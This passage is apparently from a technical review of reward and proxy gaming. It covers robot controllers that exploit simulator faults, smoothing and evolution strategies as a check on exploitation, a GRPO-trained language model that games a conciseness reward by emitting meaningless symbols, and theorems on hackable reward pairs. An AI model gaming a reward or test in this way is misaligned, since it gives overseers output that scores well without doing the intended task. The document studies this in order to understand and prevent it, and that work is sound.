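This does not help with the billiard ball that misses. For that, they added weak artificial forces between nearby bodies, as contact-invariant optimisation does. In an ordinary simulation, these forces made a four-legged robot hover as if it were standing on foam. Paulus and colleagues therefore used them only to compute gradients. If $F$ is the real simulator's rate of change and $\tilde F$ includes the artificial forces, the program computes

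$$\dot x = \operatorname{stop}(F) + \tilde F - \operatorname{stop}(\tilde F) ,$$

where "stop" leaves a value unchanged but makes its derivative zero. The two $\tilde F$ terms cancel in value, so the robot moves according to $F$. Only the middle term has a derivative, so the gradient comes from $\tilde F$.

The 2012 method allowed impossible forces to improve the score until the penalties removed them. Here they never affect the score, so the optimiser cannot exploit them. However, the gradient is deliberately wrong for the simulation, so following it may not improve the score. In the control experiments the score often worsened between updates, so the program kept the best of 32 attempts each time it planned.

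In one of these experiments, a simulated prosthetic arm had to bounce a ball to a simulated human hand, which had to catch it. The objective measured only the ball's distance from its target, and the ball initially missed both hands. The gradient method solved the task only with the artificial forces. A method that tried up to 1,024 random plans at a time came close, but had difficulty holding the ball steady. These control tests were all in simulation. On real recordings of a 10-centimetre cube thrown onto a table, the gradients recovered the cube's side length to within about 5%. This objective is harder to game because the simulated cube has to match the recorded motion of a real one.

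Kučera and Zimmermann (2026), in *Ostrich*, solve for hard contact directly within each time step and differentiate the solution. They first tested how closely three simulators reproduced the path of a real 106-kilogram robot driving over a pallet when given its recorded wheel commands. They then gave each simulator 25 random problems in which the robot had to drive past a box and stop at a target.

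| Simulator | Error on real runs | Problems solved with its gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | 0.208 m | 100% |
| Newton Semi-Implicit (springs) | 0.268 m | 8% |
| MuJoCo, with gradients from MJX | 0.315 m | 16% |

The spring simulator reproduced the real runs better than MuJoCo but solved fewer problems, so an accurate simulation does not guarantee useful gradients. Evolution strategies, which use only the scores, solved five of the problems on Ostrich in about the same time as its gradients, but needed about 1,800 simulated runs per problem, compared with 50 for the gradients.

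Ostrich's own gradients failed on a longer drive over rough ground, growing by about 13% at each of 125 steps, or by a factor of more than four million overall. Kučera and Zimmermann therefore left out the effect of movement on the shape of each contact, and 45 of 50 runs then came within half a metre of the target path. They did not try the optimised commands on the real robot. Because the recorded commands were not optimised against the simulator, they test its ordinary accuracy but cannot show which of its errors an optimiser would find.

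### From simulator to robot

Running an optimised motion on a real robot is the most direct test for gaming, because the motion has to work under real physics. Mordatch tested motions on Darwin-OP, a small humanoid. Those optimised for a single model often kept the robot upright, but it mostly slid on the spot instead of walking or turning. Mordatch then optimised one set of commands for ten models at once, each with slightly different masses, centres of mass and contact points. The robot then usually completed its task in 20 trials each of walking forwards, stepping sideways and turning. It took smaller steps, lifted its feet higher and put them down flat, whereas in the single-model plan the foot rolled from heel to toe and barely cleared the ground.

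This is similar to optimising an aerofoil for several speeds, and it helps because, as *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) notes, stiffness, damping and friction are often hard to measure. A failure on a robot does not by itself prove gaming. The play in Darwin-OP's gears, which the model left out, could upset any movement, but it cannot alone explain the difference between the two sets of trials, because the robot had the same gears in both. The single-model plan probably depended on details that were true only in the model.

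Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to imitate recordings of running, jumping, fighting and dancing. The reward came from a learned model, which compared the robot's movement with the recording, but the results also matter for hand-written rewards because the error they studied was in the floor. Their simulator multiplies the contact force by

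$$s_\kappa(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa d}} ,$$

where $d$ is how deep the foot has sunk into the floor and $\kappa$ is the stiffness. If $d$ is in metres, a foot 1 centimetre above the floor gets a multiplier of 0.38 at $\kappa = 50$ and 0.05 at $\kappa = 300$. After training, they moved the policies to MuJoCo and ran each of the four motions five times.

| Stiffness in training, $\kappa$ | Falls in 20 runs | Extra sinking in training, compared with MuJoCo |
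|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10.6–13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 | 8.1–10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 | 2.9–3.4 mm |

The policies trained on soft floors clearly depended on them. It is less certain that they gamed the softness, since a policy might also fall on a hard floor just because it had never trained on one.

Stiff contact makes gradients noisy, so Aditya and colleagues average them whenever a foot presses down with more than 400 newtons, which is more than the robot's weight. The simulator makes ten copies of the robot, shifts each one's foot by about a centimetre, runs them for two control steps with the same actions, and averages the results. The first-order method stalled at a low reward without this averaging, but with it, training needed less than a tenth as many samples as PPO. Unlike Paulus and colleagues' method, this one also changes the simulation slightly, because the robot continues from the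 average of the ten copies, which may be a position that none of them reached.

The trained policies also performed the motions on a real G1 without further training. This suggests that they had not relied on a fault in the simulator, although the results are shown in videos, with no success rate.

In MuJoCo, the new method followed three of the four recordings more closely than PPO. On the fourth, a jump, PPO had a slightly smaller average position error (18.0 centimetres against 18.6), but its robot kept both feet on the ground. The average hardly penalises this, because a robot that never jumps is far out of place only while the recorded body is in the air. A more realistic floor would not fix this, because the problem is how the error is measured.

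## Finite differences, random smoothing and evolution strategies, 2017 to 2026

The averaging that gives robot researchers a usable slope at a hard contact also changes which solutions score best. A high score that vanishes when the variables move slightly adds little to an average, so averaging might stop an optimiser from exploiting narrow errors in an evaluator. Finite differences are the simplest example. To measure a slope with them, someone has to choose how far to move a variable.

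### How large a step to take

Suppose the evaluator's values are wrong by up to $\delta$, because of rounding or an unfinished solver. A one-sided finite difference divides these errors by the step $h$. Curvature causes a second error, because the slope changes along the step. If the second derivative is never larger than $M$ in size, the total error is at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{h} + \frac{Mh}{2}.$$

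This bound is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\delta/M}$. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $M = 1$, the best step is 0.002, and the estimated slope is wrong by at most 0.002. A step of $10^{-6}$ could give an error of 2, and a step of 0.5 could give an error of 0.25.

Estimating a gradient from a noisy evaluator requires larger perturbations. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid whose score varied so much between attempts that it could have hidden the effect of small perturbations.

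Pass/fail tests cause a similar problem. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han studied estimates that compare pairs of perturbed language models. If both models in a pair get the same score, the comparison gives no signal. If each model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other, they tie 82% of the time. Ties are more common when the models tend to succeed on the same questions, as models with nearly the same parameters usually do.

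### From a wide step to a smoothed objective

A two-sided finite difference with a wide step is a poor estimate of the slope at $x$. It is, however, exactly the slope of the objective's average over the interval from $x-h$ to $x+h$:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\left[\frac{1}{2h}\int_{x-h}^{x+h} J(z)\,dz\right] = \frac{J(x+h) - J(x-h)}{2h}.$$

So an optimiser that takes wide steps is climbing a blurred version of the objective. Random smoothing, the averaging that Suh and colleagues applied to contact, blurs in all the variables at once. It replaces $J$ with

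$$J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[J(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\right] = \int J(z)\, p_\sigma(z - x)\, dz,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and $p_\sigma$ is the bell-shaped density of $\sigma\varepsilon$. In the integral, $x$ appears only in the density, and the gradient of $p_\sigma(z-x)$ with respect to $x$ is $p_\sigma(z-x)$ times $(z-x)/\sigma^2$. Therefore

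$$\nabla J_\sigma(x) = \int J(z)\, \frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\, p_\sigma(z-x)\, dz = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right].$$

This is why their zeroth-order estimate, which uses only values of $J$, is right on average even at a jump. Because $\varepsilon$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, one can also use a two-point version, which is usually less noisy:

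$$\nabla J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J(x+\sigma\varepsilon) - J(x-\sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\varepsilon\right].$$

An evolution strategy, in the simple form that Salimans and colleagues published in 2017, applies this method to neural networks. It makes $N$ copies of a network, perturbs all the parameters of each copy at random, scores the copies and updates the original parameters $\theta$:

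$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\varepsilon_i .$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of copy $i$, usually rescaled so that each round's scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. An evolution strategy samples random parameters rather than random actions, as a policy gradient method does.

### A hill and a spike

Suppose the proxy has an honest hill of height 1 and width 1, and far away a false spike of height 3 and width 0.05, caused by an error in the evaluator. Both are Gaussian bumps, $h\,e^{-(x-c)^2/2w^2}$, with height $h$, width $w$ and centre $c$. Smoothing turns such a bump into a lower and wider one, with height

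$$\frac{hw}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}$$

and width $\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$. The last column of the table adds a false hill of height 3 that is as wide as the honest one.

| Smoothing width, σ | Honest hill | False spike | False hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
| 0.143 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 1.34 |

The honest hill overtakes the spike at a smoothing width of about 0.14 but never overtakes the false hill, which stays exactly three times as high. Smoothing can only distinguish peaks by their width. It would help with a bug that affects a few unusual designs, but not with a formula that leaves out something the designer wants, because a missing term usually affects a wide range of designs.

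At $\sigma = 0.5$, even the spike remains as a low bump about ten times as wide as before, and an optimiser that starts beside it can still climb it and stop there.

### When the best average has the worst centre

Lehman and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with ordinary finite differences on simple two-variable landscapes. One landscape, the Donut, was a smooth hill with a small hole at the top where the score fell to zero, its lowest value. At a smoothing width of 0.16, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole. At 0.04 it stayed far enough away for most of its samples to miss the hole, and at 0.002 it stopped at the edge, much as finite differences did.

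A one-dimensional version shows why this happens. The score follows the honest hill, except that it is zero within 0.05 of the peak. With $\sigma = 0.5$, only about 8% of the samples around the peak fall into this hole. Their average score is still 0.81, higher than anywhere else, but the peak itself scores zero. Smoothing averages out a narrow hole just as it does a narrow spike. Designers normally use the centre of the samples as their final solution, so they should score that point separately.

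On the other landscapes, the best smoothing width depended on the shape:

- On a path that led uphill but became narrower, finite differences reached the end. The evolution strategy stopped early at $\sigma = 0.12$, because too many of its samples fell off the path.
- On a slope with a series of small peaks, finite differences got stuck on the first one. With $\sigma = 0.16$, the evolution strategy passed them all.
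- Where a strip with a score of zero interrupted the slope, the evolution strategy crossed it at $\sigma = 0.18$, because some samples landed on the far side. When there was nothing good on the far side, it stayed where it was.

An optimiser using finite differences could also cross the strip with enough momentum, which keeps it moving in its earlier direction. But momentum carried the optimiser into the strip even when there was nothing on the other side.

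### Walking controllers that tolerate perturbation

To see whether this matters for a larger problem, Lehman and colleagues trained networks with about 167,000 parameters to make the simulated humanoid walk quickly and efficiently. They used three methods: an evolution strategy with $\sigma = 0.02$; TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy; and a genetic algorithm, which copies the best networks with random mutations. They selected networks that scored about 6,000, so all three groups walked about equally well.

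They then perturbed each network 1,000 times and divided the median score of the perturbed versions by the original score. Across ten networks per method, those from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than the others at a perturbation width of 0.02. The genetic algorithm's networks were less robust even to the much smaller mutations used in their training, which had a width of 0.00224, so exposure to random changes was not enough to make a network robust. The evolution strategy optimises the average score of its perturbed copies, whereas the genetic algorithm keeps the highest-scoring individuals.

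TRPO's networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO never perturbs parameters, so robustness can also come from something else. More importantly for gaming, the experiment did not include a known fault in the reward. It showed that the evolution strategy found solutions whose neighbours also scored well, but a gait that exploits a simulator error could have high-scoring neighbours too.

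### Does smoothing still matter with many variables?

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, argued that the differences seen in Lehman and colleagues' two-variable landscapes fade as the number of variables grows. With $n$ variables, a Gaussian perturbation has a typical length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, while the spread of these lengths stays near $0.7\sigma$. The spread is about half the average length with two variables but less than 0.2% of it with 167,000, so the perturbed copies in the larger problem lie almost exactly on a sphere.

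The proof compares the evolution strategy with a version of finite differences that also moves in random directions. This version divides both the change in score and the direction by the length of the move. If all the lengths are nearly equal, these divisions only rescale the estimate. The finite-difference version also subtracts the score at the centre, which doesn't change the estimate on average. The two estimates therefore converge as the number of variables grows, provided there are enough samples.

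This contradicts Lehman and colleagues less than it seems to, because they compared wide perturbations with tiny ones, while the proof compares two methods that use the same perturbations. Raisbeck and colleagues say that the shared estimate matches the true slope only when $\sigma$ is small. They suspected that evolution strategies work only in that case, but the humanoid experiment is some evidence against this. Its perturbations had a length of about 8 and led to networks that differed measurably from TRPO's.

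Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the smoothed gradient approaches the ordinary one if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the model grows, provided the objective is smooth near the current parameters and meets some conditions on growth. If $\sigma$ shrinks at exactly that rate, smoothing can still have an effect in the limit. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without bound even on some simple cubic objectives.

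We can see from the honest hill why $1/\sqrt{n}$ is the natural scale for $\sigma$. If the hill has width 1 in all $n$ directions, smoothing reduces its height to $(1+\sigma^2)^{-n/2}$, which is about 0.61 for large $n$ when $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{n}$. At the same $\sigma$, a false spike with width 0.05 in every direction has practically vanished.

But if a false peak is narrow in only one direction, the honest hill overtakes it at a smoothing width of about 0.14, as before, because the other directions shrink both peaks equally. With 1,000 variables, that much smoothing would reduce the honest hill to less than a ten-thousandth of its height. Smoothing equally in all directions is therefore much better at removing errors that depend on many precise settings than errors that depend on one. Real networks have many directions that hardly affect the score, which allows wider smoothing than this example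 suggests.

### A preference for flat solutions

For small $\sigma$, a Taylor expansion shows what smoothing adds to the objective. The first-order terms average to zero because $\varepsilon$ has no preferred direction. The mixed second-order terms also average to zero because the perturbations are independent, and each squared perturbation averages to $\sigma^2$. This leaves

$$J_\sigma(x) \approx J(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

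At a maximum, the second derivatives along each coordinate are negative or zero, so smoothing lowers a sharp peak more than a flat one. The sum of these derivatives is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, studied this effect for minimisation with the two-point estimate. A simple version of their main example is the loss $\tfrac12(yz-1)^2$. Every pair of numbers with $yz = 1$ is a perfect solution, but the smoothed loss is

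$$\tfrac12\left[(yz-1)^2 + \sigma^2(y^2+z^2) + \sigma^4\right].$$

The curvature at a solution is $y^2+z^2$, which is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 16 at $(4, 0.25)$. Ordinary gradient descent with very short steps leaves $y^2 - z^2$ unchanged, so it doesn't tend to move from unbalanced solutions to balanced ones. Random smoothing shrinks this difference on average at a rate of $2\sigma^2$. This is slow, since with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$ the difference takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

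They also proved that, with a suitable $\sigma$, the method gets close to the lowest loss on any sufficiently smooth convex function (a bowl-shaped one, with no separate valleys). Among the solutions with that loss, it gets close to the one with the least curvature. However, the number of steps in their guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of variables, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. The theorem also compares curvature only among solutions with equal loss, whereas a gamed solution usually has a better proxy value than the intended one. Smoothing rejects the gamed solution only if the difference in curvature outweighs the difference in value.

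In experiments with simple classifiers, the two-point method consistently reduced curvature. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, ordinary gradient descent also reduced curvature, in most cases to a lower level than the two-point method did. They conjecture that gradient descent's large steps were responsible. Methods that use gradients can therefore tend towards flat solutions too. Designers can add a penalty on steepness to the objective instead of relying on this side effect.

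### Training a language model to give short answers

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to search the billions of parameters in a modern language model, which researchers had long thought impossible. They used only 30 perturbed copies per step, where earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* later found that larger language models need fewer copies.

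In an experiment directly relevant to gaming, they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions more concisely. The hand-written reward measured only how short an answer was, not whether it was correct. They trained the model on two questions, one of them a simple addition, and evaluated it on eight others, such as what the capital of France is.

They compared the evolution strategy with GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. Some GRPO runs also penalised KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the answer probabilities had moved, with weight β. Each method generated 30 answers per question at each step, for 1,000 steps, with four runs per setting. The table gives means and standard deviations and excludes the runs that gamed the reward.

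| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Gaming in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

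With no penalty or a very weak one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, although it had no penalty. It also reached the highest average reward in the table, so weaker optimisation alone doesn't explain why it avoided gaming.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that smoothing averages a solution's reward with those of its neighbours, and a gamed solution's neighbours usually score poorly. The second is that GRPO picks each piece of text at random, so it has many chances to hit on a symbol that earns a high reward, whereas each copy in the evolution strategy always picks the piece to which it assigns the highest probability. This second reason doesn't depend on whether peaks are flat or sharp, and is closer to the earlier point that a policy gradient can reinforce only what the policy tries.

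The results don't show which of the two explanations is right, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for the smoothing explanation. One test would be to take a GRPO model that answers in symbols, perturb its parameters with $\sigma = 0.001$, and see whether its reward collapses. If it doesn't, the gamed solution is more like the false hill than the spike, and smoothing cannot explain why the evolution strategy avoided it.

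$\sigma$ was probably large enough for smoothing to have some effect. For 7 billion parameters, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.000012, and the smoothing width of 0.001 is more than 80 times as large. This comparison is only rough, because Sarkar and colleagues' theorem describes a trend as models grow and assumes that the norm of the parameter vector does not grow with them.

The baselines are also limited, since GRPO was the only competitor in the conciseness experiment. The latest version of the study adds stronger reinforcement learning baselines, but only for mathematics and for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On Countdown, with the same Qwen model, the evolution strategy solved 66.8% of the puzzles and the best reinforcement learning method solved 57.5%. This result shows that the evolution strategy can optimise a language model well, but it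 provides little evidence about gaming, because a program can check an equation almost completely.

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that evolution strategies are "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking", and cite Lehman and colleagues' work as further support, although it tested only robustness to perturbed parameters. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* also lists reduced susceptibility among the main findings. That is a broad claim to base on one model, one reward and two training questions. GRPO with β = 0.0167 also avoided the meaningless symbols and earned almost as much reward. In this experiment, the evolution strategy had clearer advantages in that its results varied less between runs and it didn't require finding a suitable β.

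### Drift away from the original model

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) soon questioned a related result, the low KL divergence of the evolution strategy. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, they found that models trained with the strategy lost a significant part of their earlier abilities, and that their parameters changed far more than under GRPO.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared an evolution strategy with GRPO without a KL penalty by training a model with about 4 billion parameters on four tasks in succession. After the first task, Countdown, the evolution strategy had the lower KL divergence on that task (0.21 against 0.38), in line with Qiu and colleagues' result, but it disturbed unrelated tasks more. Training on mathematics with the evolution strategy moved the model's answers to chemistry questions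 by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. Averaged over three repetitions, the drift on other tasks was 53% as large as the drift on the trained task for the evolution strategy, though this figure varied widely, and 23% for GRPO. The paper concludes that the evolution strategy's KL advantage is "not universal".

They explain the drift as a random walk. Many directions in parameter space hardly affect the score, so the scores there are unrelated to the perturbations, and each update adds pure noise with variance $\alpha^2/N$ to every parameter. After $T$ steps, the expected squared distance from the start is

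$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, n\, T}{N}.$$

With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and 100 steps per task), the formula predicts a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, compared with 1.00 and 1.84 for GRPO. Almost all of the movement was therefore noise, yet the model learned the tasks about as well as it did with GRPO.

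This noise does not raise the reward, so it is not gaming. But the reward does not penalise it either, and it can damage abilities the designer wanted to keep. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the evolution strategy's model fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy's model gained 2.2 points and GRPO's lost 1.3. When the model trained on chemistry alone, training for 300 steps instead of 100 raised its accuracy from 68.1% to 76.5%. When it trained on the four tasks in sequence, using 300 steps per task caused sharp losses on the earlier tasks.

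## When raising a proxy lowers the true objective, 2020 to 2026

The evolution strategy's model lost general knowledge that its reward did not measure, but random drift caused the loss, which did not increase the reward. Omitted qualities are at more systematic risk when they compete with rewarded ones for time, money or material. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), first presented in 2020, gives conditions under which this competition is certain to leave the designer worse off.

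### What happens to the features left out

The model describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which the designer values. The true objective $U(s)$ and the use of resources $C(s)$ both rise with every attribute of the state $s$. $C(s)$ may not exceed zero, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The optimiser may take any feasible path, as long as the proxy eventually gets as high as it can.

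If the path settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimiser could still improve the proxy by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so the state would not be final. An optimiser flattens a car to zero height for the same reason.

Whether this hurts the designer depends on how bad the lowest value is. For example, suppose two attributes, $a$ and $b$, are measured from a normal level and constrained by $a + b \le 0$. The proxy is $a$, and the true objective is $U = -e^{-a} - e^{-b}$, so a shortage of either attribute lowers $U$ much more than an equal surplus raises it.

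| $a$ | $b$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

An optimiser that starts in the first row ends up no worse than it began if $b$ cannot fall below −1, but far worse if $b$ can fall to −5. If $U$ were $a + b$ instead, every row would be worth zero, so giving up $b$ for $a$ would never do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem separates these cases. It assumes that, for every level $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Under this assumption, optimising any incomplete proxy must end below any given $u$, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The exponential objective satisfies the assumption, but $U = a + b$ does not, because the states worth at least $u$ form an unbounded strip. The assumption usually holds when each attribute has diminishing returns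 or rising costs.

The theorem holds for every optimisation algorithm, but it assumes that the optimiser pushes the proxy to its limit. The loss can also be modest if each attribute's lowest possible value is tolerable. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system divides its resources among advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can total at most 100, and the true objective is the sum of the values. The best balance gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, maximising only revenue and engagement gives 7.07 for each and zero for the other two, for a total of 14.1.

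Economists have a theory of a similar problem in employment, where people shift their effort towards the tasks their employer measures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory, which goes back to Holmström and Milgrom (1991), to AI systems. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes it as proving that an agent must under-invest in any dimension of quality that the evaluation omits.

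Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. If the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, each gain in a suitably written proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of the omitted attributes. Alternatively, the designer can keep changing the proxy so that it rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

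which is the benefit per unit of resource. In the recommendation example this equals $1/(2s_i)$, so the designer would reward whatever is scarcest. For a short distance, improvement is then certain, provided the optimiser does not waste resources, and after that the designer has to update the proxy again. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each stage, the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the rest fixed.

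Drela's repeated rounds of aerofoil constraints were an informal version of this updating. The formal version requires more of designers, who must know how much each attribute matters at every stage. A designer who knew that could have written a much better proxy at the start.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

A proxy can differ from the true objective without omitting anything, for example by giving two terms the wrong weights. Skalse and colleagues therefore considered any two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$, with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

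$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner values more, even though it still omits the kitchen.

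The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic half the time and do nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The proxy scores the first policy higher, by 0.5 to 0.4, but the owner prefers the second by 1.4 to 0.5.

Random policies cause this trouble in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's expected return is

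$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where the visit count $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. We can therefore picture each reward as an arrow in the space of visit counts, pointing in the direction in which the return rises fastest. From a policy that gives every action some probability, it is possible to move a little way in any direction that the environment allows. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two arrows within those directions, scaled to length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. A small move along $d = r_1 - r_2$ changes the returns in proportion to

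$$r_1 \cdot d = 1 - \cos\theta \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_2 \cdot d = \cos\theta - 1 .$$

Unless $\theta$ is zero, the first return rises and the second falls. The only unhackable pairs are therefore those in which one reward gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. Adding a potential-based shaping bonus to a reward, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged.

The same argument applies to any set of policies with some volume, however small, so it does not help to consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

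Finite sets are different because their policies have gaps between them. If one gradually turns the arrow from the true reward towards its opposite, the ranking of a finite set stays the same until two policies tie. At the first tie, the new reward has not yet reversed any pair, so it is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this proof. If all the visit counts lie on one line, as they always do with only two policies, the first tie makes every policy equal and the new reward is useless. The theorem holds outside this case.

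The same paper extends the impossibility result to evaluators. A designer may have the right reward but train the policy in a simulator that predicts the effects of actions slightly wrongly. The simulator is exploitable if some small change to the policy raises its return in the simulator but lowers it in reality. When policies can vary continuously, any simulator that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable, unless it gives every policy the same return.

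Many of these conflicts may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also counts only conflicts larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability of any outcome of a single action. No conflict larger than $\varepsilon$ can then occur if the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

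With $\varepsilon = 1$ and an error of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, about enough for a discount factor of 0.99. This accuracy requirement is very demanding, but it covers the worst possible simulator with a given error, and most simulators will do better.

### Which policies the optimiser reaches

Skalse and colleagues made no assumption about the path an optimiser takes. They point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that their definition is arguably too strict because it also counts harmless conflicts between the proxy and the true reward. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes passes up policies that would solve climate change, which have a high true value and a low proxy value, but it was never likely to find them.

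*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that hackability does not show whether training produces a good or bad policy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward from the gap that an optimiser encounters. Unhackability is a strict condition, but it is easier to meet over a smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected reward is unhackable over a set of just two policies, the best one for that reward and a reference policy. The proof guarantees that switching between these two is safe, but it does not cover the policies in between.

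*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that policy gradient training can be slow to reach the best output because it first moves towards a mediocre one. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model initially produces the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward, $J$, is then −0.62. The gradient of $J$ with respect to each output's logit, $\pi(y)\,(R(y) - J)$, is 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the model moves towards the mediocre output first. Once it produces little else, $J$ is close to 0.8 and the gradient for the best output is very small. The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

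A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1 avoids this trap. It is hackable because it ranks some policies in the wrong order, but training on it can raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The proof assumes exact gradients and a single input, but the researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. When each instruction earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the one that was easier at the start, but it could learn both when it earned a point only for following both. Partial credit worked better in other cases, so the experiment does not support a general rule against it.

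### Nine faulty rewards and stronger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when more capable agents are trained on faulty proxies. They wrote nine such proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a highway, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and then measured the true reward.

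| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost omitted | Yes | Yes |
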